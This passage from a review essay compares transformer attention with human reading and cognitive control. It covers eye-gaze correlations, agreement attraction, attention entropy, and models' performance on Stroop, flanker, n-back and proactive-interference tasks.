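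The first layer usually matched dwell time best, and larger models did not match it better than smaller ones. For a version of BERT that ignores capital letters, the first-layer correlation was 0.82 for an Agatha Christie novel and 0.71 for short passages from news, magazines and fiction. It was 0.72 when twelve people read sentences and answered questions afterward, but only 0.32 when the same people saw the question while reading and could search for the answer.

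The way Bensemann and colleagues combined sentences probably raised these correlations. They expressed both measures as shares of the sentence total, then pooled the words from all sentences. An average word gets 20 percent of both totals in a five-word sentence and 5 percent in a twenty-word sentence, so the two measures would correlate even if they were unrelated within every sentence. The researchers left out one-word sentences because both shares were always 100 percent, but other short sentences cause a milder version of the same problem. When they calculated shares within paragraphs instead, many of the correlations became much weaker.

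A correlation within sentences could still come from simple properties of the words. People look longer at long and rare words and often skip short ones. If word length correlated at 0.8 with both dwell time and a model's attention, those two would correlate at 0.64 even with no other connection between them. Word position could have the same effect if readers slowed down near the end of a sentence and a model also gave more weight to tokens there. In either case, a model could match human gaze without retrieving anything the way people do.

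In *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks*, Mouratidi and Poesio (2025) tested some of these explanations. BERT gave more attention to longer and rarer words. But its attention also improved predictions of eye movements in a regression that already included word length, frequency, surprisal and whether a word was a function word, so those properties don't explain the whole relationship. They did not list sentence length or word position among their controls, and they used shares within sentences, so part of the improvement could come from those factors.

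They also found a much lower correlation for Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, than for BERT (0.4 at best, compared with 0.69). One would expect the reverse if the correlation measured similarity to human reading, because Llama receives words from left to right, roughly as readers do, while BERT can also use words that a reader has not reached yet. But the two models also differ greatly in size and training, so reading direction may not explain the gap.

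Mouratidi and Poesio gave both models instructions like those the human readers received, but BERT's correlation still fell from 0.69 to 0.56 when people were searching for a particular kind of information. The instructions apparently did not make BERT's attention selective in the way a goal makes a reader's.

*Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with established cognitive models of reading. Attention flow, which traces how information can pass between words through all the layers, was competitive with E-Z Reader, a model designed to explain eye movements. But E-Z Reader relies heavily on how frequent and predictable words are, so matching its performance is useful for predicting gaze but gives little evidence about how readers find the subject of a verb.

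### Interference in GPT-2 and later models

Experiments on agreement avoid most of these problems because they change very little. "Cabinet" and "cabinets" are almost the same length and appear in the same position, and researchers measure the response to the same verb.

Ryu and Lewis found that GPT-2 showed agreement attraction. Its surprisal at an ungrammatical verb was lower when a distracting noun matched the verb in number, and people likewise read such verbs faster. They also identified an attention head that usually linked verbs to their subjects. This head spread its weight more widely when a distractor matched, as cue-based retrieval predicts. For reflexive pronouns such as "herself", they found an effect on surprisal but none on attention.

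The attention head finding is more interesting because it concerns the mechanism as well as the behavior. But attention weights can change without affecting a model's output. To connect the two findings, researchers would need to ablate the head or restore its attention weight on the subject, then test whether the attraction effect on surprisal disappears.

The behavioral match is also narrower than it first seemed. Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters on sentences from the experiments by Wagers and colleagues. They included cases in which people show no attraction, since a humanlike model should show none there either. People reliably show attraction only when the subject is singular and the verb is wrongly plural.

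All eleven models showed attraction in sentences like "the slogan on the posters were". A matching distractor lowered the verb's surprisal by 2.4 bits on average, which makes the verb about five times as probable. Nine models also showed some attraction when a plural subject had a singular verb. The human data don't show this effect, although few researchers have looked for it.

The models did worse on relative clauses, such as "the sailors who the captain were watching". People showed the same pattern as before, but none of the models reproduced it, and the models' predictions differed widely. One possible reason is the distractor's position, since "posters" stands between the subject and the verb, while "sailors" comes before both. If the models' errors depend on which noun is nearest the verb, they could resemble human errors in the first construction but not in the second.

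### Measuring how far attention spreads

Ryu and Lewis measured the spread of attention by its entropy, which is low when one token gets most of the weight and high when many tokens share it. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, adapted the measure to ordinary text, where some words have many more words before them than others. For token $i$, normalized attention entropy is

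$$\text{NAE}_i=-\frac{1}{\log_2(i-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}p_j\log_2 p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the attention weight on earlier token $j$, divided by the total weight on all earlier tokens. This excludes the current token's weight on itself. Dividing the entropy by $\log_2(i-1)$, its maximum for $i-1$ tokens, scales it to between 0 and 1.

Suppose the fifth token in a text gives itself a weight of 0.2 and divides the other 0.8 among the four tokens before it.

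| | Weights on earlier tokens | Values of $p_j$ | Entropy | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.68, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.85 bits | 0.42 |
| Spread | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 bits | 1 |

Oh and Schuler calculated this for each head in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 model and added up the results. In the most successful version, they multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, as Kobayashi and colleagues had recommended. This keeps attention sinks from dominating the measure.

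They compared the results with the Natural Stories corpus, for which 181 people read ten stories one word at a time, pressing a key to see the next word. When entropy was one standard deviation higher, people took 6.87 milliseconds longer per word, compared with 2.56 milliseconds for surprisal in the same analysis. But entropy did not significantly improve predictions for the Dundee corpus, which records the eye movements of ten people reading newspaper editorials. A related measure, how much the weights shift from one word to the next, improved predictions for both corpora, but its effect for the editorials was only 1.05 milliseconds, compared with 3.81 for surprisal.

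The Natural Stories result could partly reflect how GPT-2 divides words into tokens. If a word consisted of several tokens, Oh and Schuler added up the tokens' entropies. A word with two tokens at 0.6 each therefore scored 1.2, although its attention was no more spread out than that of a one-token word at 0.6. Rare words are more likely to consist of several tokens, and people read them more slowly. The analysis controlled for word length and frequency but not for the number of tokens.

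Entropy also can't predict reading times without an account of what happens after retrieval. A competing noun should spread attention both in Van Dyke's sentences and in "the key to the cabinets are", but it slows readers in the first case and speeds them up in the second. In published stories, where agreement errors are rare, the slowing probably dominates.

### Attention over words and attention over phrases

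The items in memory could be single words, or phrases that the reader has already put together. Yoshida and colleagues tested both possibilities with two models of the same size: an ordinary transformer and Transformer Grammar, which also represents the syntactic structure of a sentence. When a phrase ends, Transformer Grammar combines it into one vector, and later words can attend to that vector but not to the individual words in the phrase.

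The researchers trained three copies of each model on articles from the Wall Street Journal and calculated attention entropy for the Natural Stories corpus. They then added the entropy to a regression that already included word length, frequency and surprisal from both models.

| | Attention over words | Attention over phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in fit (log-likelihood) | 35.2 | 96.3 |
| Extra reading time per standard deviation of entropy | 1.77 ms | 2.91 ms |

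Both effects are small compared with the average reading time of 335 milliseconds, but each model explained something that the other did not. Attention over phrases predicted reading times better for several types of verb, and attention over words did better for possessive pronouns such as "her". Yoshida and colleagues conclude that people keep two kinds of representation in memory and that attention could describe how they retrieve both.

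Entropy remained useful when the researchers added a measure of how far back readers had to reach for a related phrase. This suggests that entropy doesn't just measure decay, the gradual fading of older items.

It is less clear whether combining phrases into single vectors caused the improvement. A version that received the same syntactic information but did not combine phrases improved the fit by 86.3, compared with 96.1 for the full model in the same test, and the results varied considerably between training runs. The researchers also gave the models the correct structure of each sentence, which readers have to work out as they go, but they report similar results when they used several possible structures instead.

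Agreement attraction is hard to explain if memory holds only phrases. By the time the verb arrives, Transformer Grammar has combined "the key to the cabinets" into one vector, so "cabinets" is no longer a separate item that the verb could match by mistake. The error would have to come from a trace of the plural in the combined vector. Wagers and colleagues rejected a similar explanation, in which readers store the wrong number for the subject. The conclusion that people also remember individual words avoids this difficulty.

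### Perfect memory and limited memory

The biggest mismatch between transformers and readers is that a transformer can access its whole context without loss, because keys and values don't fade. People forget wording quickly and have to rely on slow, error-prone retrieval. The same mismatch complicates comparisons between induction heads and human recall of word lists.

A transformer also performs far more retrievals than a human reader is thought to. Timkey and Linzen note that the smallest GPT-2 model has 144 attention heads. If each head retrieves something, the model performs 144 retrievals per word, whereas in the theory a reader performs only one or two.

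To get closer to the theory, Timkey and Linzen built a recurrent network with a single attention head that could attend only to earlier words. They did not specify what the head should attend to, but at a verb it gave the most weight to the subject more often than chance. It also showed interference from number and meaning. As an example of interference from meaning, people judge "the drawer with the knife cut the bread" more plausible than "the drawer with the handle cut the bread" because a knife can cut.

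One retrieval per word is enough to produce interference. The network doesn't have to forget anything, because two good matches split the attention weight even if it stores both perfectly. Interference is therefore a reasonable point of similarity between transformers and people, but a transformer can show it without the limits that force people to retrieve things.

If those limits shape how people read, adding them to a transformer should make its predictions more humanlike. In August 2026, *Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang and colleagues) tested four ways of adding them. All four come from engineering research and were not designed as models of memory.

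| Limit | What reduces attention to an earlier word |
|---|---|
| Distance penalty | The number of tokens since that word |
| Sliding window | A cutoff after a few tokens in each layer |
| Forgetting gate | Each token since that word, by an amount that depends on the token |
| Stick-breaking | Tokens in between that match the query |

The first two depend only on distance, while the other two depend on content. Stick-breaking attention starts with the most recent token and gives each token a fraction of the remaining weight. If "are" matches "key" at 0.5 and "cabinets" at 0.6, and we ignore the words in between, "cabinets" gets 0.6 and "key" gets half of the remaining 0.4, or 0.2. If the closer noun were "cabinet" and matched at only 0.1, "key" would get 0.45.

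The researchers trained small models with two or four layers on three collections of text, which gave six settings. They measured how well each model's surprisal predicted human reading times in six corpora. One of the content-based limits ranked first in five of the six settings, but no limit was significantly better than an ordinary transformer. The sliding window was significantly worse in every setting. A distance penalty, which earlier studies had found helpful, beat the ordinary transformer in only two settings, and not significantly.

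Bu and colleagues see the ranking as a hint that the words in between matter more than distance. The details fit similarity-based interference less well. The forgetting gate beat the distance penalty in all six settings, but stick-breaking, which is closer to the theory, did so in only four. In stick-breaking, a word in between takes attention away only if it matches what the current word needs, whereas a forgetting gate weakens all earlier words by the same factor, regardless of the cues.

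Differences in model quality may also explain part of the ranking. Models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better, with a correlation of −0.92 between prediction error and fit to reading times. A limit could therefore rank higher because it helps a small model learn, even if it doesn't make the model's memory more like a human's.

Reading times for ordinary text may also be too insensitive a test. Most sentences don't contain two nouns that compete closely for the same verb, so a model with humanlike interference would have few chances to differ from the others. A more direct way to find out whether any of these limits produces human errors would be to test the same models on sentences like "the key to the cabinets are", and on the relative clauses where all eleven models failed in the study by von der Malsburg and Padó.

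## Stroop tests and the control of attention

Psychologists often use the Stroop task, which J. Ridley Stroop described in 1935, to test whether people can keep to a goal when other information conflicts with it. People see color words and must name the color of the ink. If the word "red" appears in blue ink, the right answer is "blue", but most adults read so automatically that "red" comes to mind first. They answer more slowly and make more mistakes than when the word and the ink match.

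The same picture can be used for two tasks, reading the words or naming their colors, so only the person's goal determines which answer is right. Naming the color of a mismatched word requires executive control, the ability to keep to a goal by suppressing a stronger but unwanted response. Psychologists measure interference by how much slower or less accurate people are with mismatched words than with matching ones.

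Models that accept images can also do the Stroop task. Like people, they have had far more training in reading words than in naming ink colors, so they face a similar conflict.

### Naming colors in longer lists

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave the Stroop task to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. PNAS Nexus published the final version in June 2026. Each picture contained 1 to 40 words. Dolan (2026) reports in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* that some lists had only matching color words, some had only mismatched ones and some had both. Others had neutral office words or strings of the letter X.

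The table shows accuracy in naming the colors of mismatched words, as reported in the journal's news release, *AI fails classic attention test*, and TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. The number of correct words is based on the assumption that the percentages refer to individual words.

| Words in list | GPT-4o | Correct words | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correct words |
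|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 4.6 | – | – |
| 10 | 57% | 5.7 | – | – |
| 20 | 22% | 4.4 | 76% | 15.2 |
| 40 | 15% | 6.0 | 24% | 9.6 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell sharply as the lists got longer, but it named about five colors correctly at every length. It may have named the first few colors and then started reading the words instead. Checking this would require the results for each position in the list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't fit this pattern, since it got fewer words right in the longest lists than in lists half as long.

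Once a model starts reading the words instead of naming the ink colors, it may have trouble stopping. After it answers "red" to the word "red" in blue ink, that answer stays in its context as an example of the wrong task. Attention heads that copy earlier patterns could help continue it. Mixed lists may be especially hard for a similar reason. When word and ink match, both tasks have the same answer, so the model's correct answers don't indicate which task it is doing. Accuracy on the mismatched words in mixed lists was close to 0 percent.

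The models failed to name the colors correctly when the list was long and the words suggested other answers. List length alone doesn't explain the errors, because the models read words almost perfectly and were very accurate at naming the colors of matching words and of strings of X. They could therefore find many colors in a picture and name them in order.

According to TechRadar's account of the paper, people stay about 95 percent accurate in sessions of up to an hour. But people can look at one word at a time, which turns a long list into a series of one-word tasks, while a model receives the whole image before it gives its first answer.

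In September 2025 the researchers ran smaller tests on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found only slight improvements. Newer models have since replaced all five. There seem to be no published Stroop results for the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether they still fail on long lists.

The closest recent evidence is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark from November. It tests 18 current models on tasks that people find easy, such as listing the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but were less reliable when they had to succeed repeatedly on related prompts. Visual perception errors made up 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped less with these than with text. Current models can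 still misjudge simple pictures, but these tasks don't measure whether a model can suppress a competing answer.

### Conflict tasks in other models

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. In their Stroop task, a written color label replaced the ink color.

| | Accuracy without conflict | Accuracy with conflict | Answered with the word despite conflict |
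|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |

Conflict lowered the models' accuracy by 37 percentage points on average and people's by only 5. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the drop was only about 4 points larger than in people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that size helps, although Hou and colleagues found no reliable relationship between size and interference across all the models.

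The text version also differs from the test people took because a model receives both the word and the color label as text, so reading loses its usual advantage over naming a color. A model that answers with the word may be reporting the wrong one of two written items, which is a failure to follow the instruction but not necessarily a failure to suppress an automatic response.

In the flanker task, another common test of executive control, people respond to the middle item in a row and ignore its neighbors. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which X and C require one response and B and V the other, so the neighbors in "B B C B B" match the wrong response. Six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families were right on 40 to 60 percent of such trials, compared with 93 to 96 percent for people. The study by Hou and colleagues, which used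 arrows, found only slightly more interference in models than in people overall, but far more in the 18 models that were better than chance on trials without conflict.

Models can fail these tasks even when they can access earlier text very well. The models that de Langis and colleagues tested repeated 50 digits almost perfectly, while people typically manage about seven. But they did poorly on the Wisconsin card sorting task, in which a person must work out from feedback whether to sort cards by color, shape or number, and then notice when the rule changes. The best result was 52 percent, compared with 77 percent for healthy adults.

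The n-back task combines memory with selection. In the 2-back version, a person sees a series of letters and reports whether the current one matches the letter two places earlier. Hou and colleagues found that models wrongly reported a match for 33 percent of ordinary nonmatching letters, compared with 7 percent for people. The largest models were no closer to people on this measure. All the letters remained in the context, so the models still had access to them. Some may have misunderstood the task, an explanation Hou and colleagues credit to earlier n-back research.

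If one missing control mechanism caused all these failures, models that did badly on one control task should also do badly on the others. Hou and colleagues sorted their tasks into five groups, one containing Stroop, flanker and a task that requires withholding a response. Scores from the same group did not reliably improve predictions of how a new model family would perform, and about 15 percent of random groupings did at least as well. This is weak evidence against a single cause, because the analysis combined all five groups and could have missed a relationship within one of them.

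Researchers also disagree about what interference means. In *Machine Psychophysics* (2025), Luo, Wang and colleagues tested 108 vision-language models on Stroop and flanker pictures with two possible answers. The models were significantly less accurate when the pictures contained conflicts, though some were nearly perfect even then. Models such as GPT-4o, which handled the standard tasks well, made more errors in harder versions where the answer options also contained conflicts. Luo and colleagues compare this pattern to that of people with limited processing time, and conclude that a limited form of humanlike executive function may have emerged.

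Patel and colleagues also found a humanlike effect in short lists but emphasized the collapse in longer ones. The two sets of results are compatible because a model can have some control in easy conditions and lose it in harder ones. Interference shows that the irrelevant word affects the answer, while high accuracy despite it is evidence of control.

### When old values compete with the latest one

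Conflict can also come from information that used to be correct. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. Someone asked for the latest value may remember an earlier one instead. Psychologists call this proactive interference.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this in models from several companies. They gave each model a stream of updates to 46 categories and asked for the latest value in every category. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, each doubling lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. At first, most errors were values from shortly before the last update. With more updates, the models gave much older values and eventually some that had never appeared. People also experience such interference, but Wang and Sun say that human accuracy usually levels off.

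Softmax is one possible explanation. Suppose an attention head scores the latest value 3 points higher than each earlier one. With 9 earlier values, the latest gets 69 percent of the weight. With 99 it gets 17 percent, and with 399 it gets 5 percent. To keep that weight constant, the head would have to increase the difference in scores as earlier values were added.

This can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Wang and Sun varied only how many categories the model had to report. The number of categories and updates stayed the same, so each latest value competed with just as many earlier values. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when it had to report two categories but less than 5 percent accurate when it had to report 46. With 46, as in the long Stroop lists, the model had to give many answers in a row despite similar information that could lead to wrong ones.

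Larger models resisted interference better, while the length of the context window made no significant difference. Telling models to disregard earlier values helped only slightly, which suggests that instructions don't reliably control which information a model uses.

### What else could cause the errors

A model's score on a Stroop picture depends on its image encoder as well as on self-attention in its language model. The encoder first turns the picture into vectors, and it may represent the word more clearly than the ink color.

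In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP, a model that scores how well pictures match sentences, on color words printed in mismatched ink. CLIP picked the right sentence about the word 97.8 percent of the time, but the right sentence about the ink only about 20 percent of the time. It computes the same image vector for both questions, so the task can't change how it represents the picture. Changing that vector along directions linked to words reliably shifted CLIP's preferences, while changing it along directions linked to color had much less effect.

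Many vision-language models use an encoder of this kind to process pictures, so some of their Stroop errors could arise before the instruction has any influence. The results with strings of X don't rule this out, because color may be easier to read from an image vector when no real word is present. When Teker and colleagues scrambled the letters of the color words, about 78 percent of CLIP's answers matched the ink.

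*What Color Is the Text?* (2025) also points to the encoder. Models had been improving on color-perception tests, but Stroop-like errors returned when researchers put the question inside the picture, which meant the same encoder had to process both the question and the conflicting word.

The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. Teker and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-7B on single mismatched words with several prompts, and its accuracy ranged from 24 to 97 percent. It was right 31 percent of the time when told to ignore the written word, and 60 percent of the time with a shorter prompt that asked for the ink color. The architecture and pictures were the same each time, so a fixed limit of self-attention can't explain the difference. Such a limit could still explain failures that persist under the best prompt, especially in long lists, which this experiment didn't include.

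Step-by-step reasoning can also remove much of the interference. In the flanker task, de Langis and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions that still use self-attention but write out their reasoning before answering. Accuracy on conflicting trials rose from 47 to 91 percent for a Llama model and from 64 to 98.5 percent for a Qwen model. However, the reasoning versions often wrote hundreds of words to solve a problem that takes people less than a second. Reasoning also brought little or no improvement in card sorting.

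Patel argues in the interview with Dolan that a model that uses reasoning or code avoids the test instead of passing it. GPT-5 could solve the task perfectly by writing and running code, but people can also cheat by blurring their vision so that they can't read the words. The objection is sound if the purpose is to compare self-attention with human attention, since measuring pixel colors with a program involves no conflict between word and color.

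The objection matters less if the question is what an AI system can do. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) define executive functions by what a system accomplishes and recommend testing the system together with its built-in tools. They acknowledge that this is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

The behavioral scores aren't enough to identify self-attention as the source of the errors. De Langis and colleagues say that their results don't reveal a model's internal computations. A more direct approach is to study attention while a model does the task. Gong and Zhang set out to do this in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* by training small transformers on n-back. Researchers could also give long Stroop lists to similarly trained networks without self-attention. If those networks failed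 in the same way, self-attention would be an unlikely cause.

### Do transformers need a separate gate?

Patel and colleagues base their conclusion on architecture as well as test scores. According to the abstract of the final paper, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, transformers "lack an explicit architecture" for executive control. On this view, a goal in the human brain can prioritize one kind of information from the start and inhibit a strong but unwanted response, while transformer attention can only reduce that response's influence.

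The argument has some force because softmax weights never reach zero, so a little unwanted information can always get through. As in the example with old values, small shares for each competitor can add up to a large one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) similarly proposes adding a separate executive gate to AI systems, modeled on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

But people can't completely ignore the written word either, or there would be no Stroop effect. The difference between people and models may therefore be in how strongly they suppress the word.

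Transformers can also use instructions to control attention without a separate gate. If the prompt asks for the ink color, attention heads can carry that information to the position where the model produces its answer. The queries at that position depend on the residual stream, so they can change with the instruction and match keys that represent color instead of words. If the instruction comes before the picture, it can also change the keys and values that the language model computes for the picture.

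In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) showed that self-attention can learn to act as a gate. They trained a transformer with two layers, four attention heads and no MLP layers. It had to track the symbols in two memory slots. Each step named a slot and a symbol, and the model judged whether the slot already held that symbol. An instruction, "store" or "ignore", determined whether the new symbol replaced the old one.

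The model reached 100 percent accuracy. In its second layer, steps marked "store" received 86.8 percent of the attention weight and steps marked "ignore" received 0.4 percent. When Traylor and colleagues replaced the keys of a "store" step with those from an otherwise identical "ignore" step, attention moved away from that step in every case. The keys therefore acted as an input gate, controlling which symbols were available later. The queries acted as an output gate, selecting the slot needed for the current answer.

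This shows that self-attention can implement a gate, but not that large models have a general one. The small transformer learned a single task from 6 million training examples, and it didn't have to overcome a stronger habit such as reading.

There is some evidence of control inside a larger model. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Xiaoyang Hu (2025) showed 13 models pictures of two color words and had them name the ink color of each. When the second word didn't match its ink, twelve models gave the correct color a higher probability if the first word was also mismatched. Psychologists find a similar effect in people and often explain it by saying that conflict prompts people to exert more control. The exception, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, already answered every trial correctly, as did a smaller Qwen model.

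The effect may have a simpler cause in models. If a model correctly names the ink of a mismatched first word, its answer is an example of the right task, whereas the answer for a matching word fits both naming the ink and reading the word. Hu acknowledges that conflict may help models identify the task.

Hu then looked for the cause in InternVL 3.5 4B and removed a group of features in layers 24 and 25 that were more active after a first conflict. The table shows the error rate for a mismatched second word.

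| First word | Errors before removal | Errors after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Matched its ink | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Did not match its ink | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Removing the features had little effect when the second word matched its ink, so they seem to help the model deal with conflict. But the model would still answer correctly on matching words if it had switched to reading, because the word and the ink give the same answer. The features were also active in many other contexts, and after their removal the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of a color. Hu doesn't report the effect of removing other equally active features, so the damage may have been less specific than it appears.

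Hu found these features with transcoders, which approximate what MLP layers compute. If the features help the model keep to its goal, part of the control lies outside self-attention, although they could still influence attention in later layers. A search for executive control limited to attention heads could miss that part.

Other parts of a transformer can select information. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies attention heads by whether they help a task, interfere with it or make no difference, and finds that following instructions and learning from examples in the context rely on separable mechanisms. A head can avoid contributing by attending to an attention sink, and the gated heads that Qiu and colleagues tested have an explicit gate for this.

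Patel's claim in the interview is more modest than the paper's title suggests. He says that language models could probably learn to handle longer Stroop lists with more training, but that the skill would be specific to that task. People can apply a new rule without practicing it thousands of times. Models can also follow many new instructions without further training, so the remaining disagreement is about how reliably models do this when a strong habit favors another answer. Training a model on long Stroop lists would be informative if the model also improved at unfamiliar conflict tasks, such as naming the font of a word that spells the name of another font.
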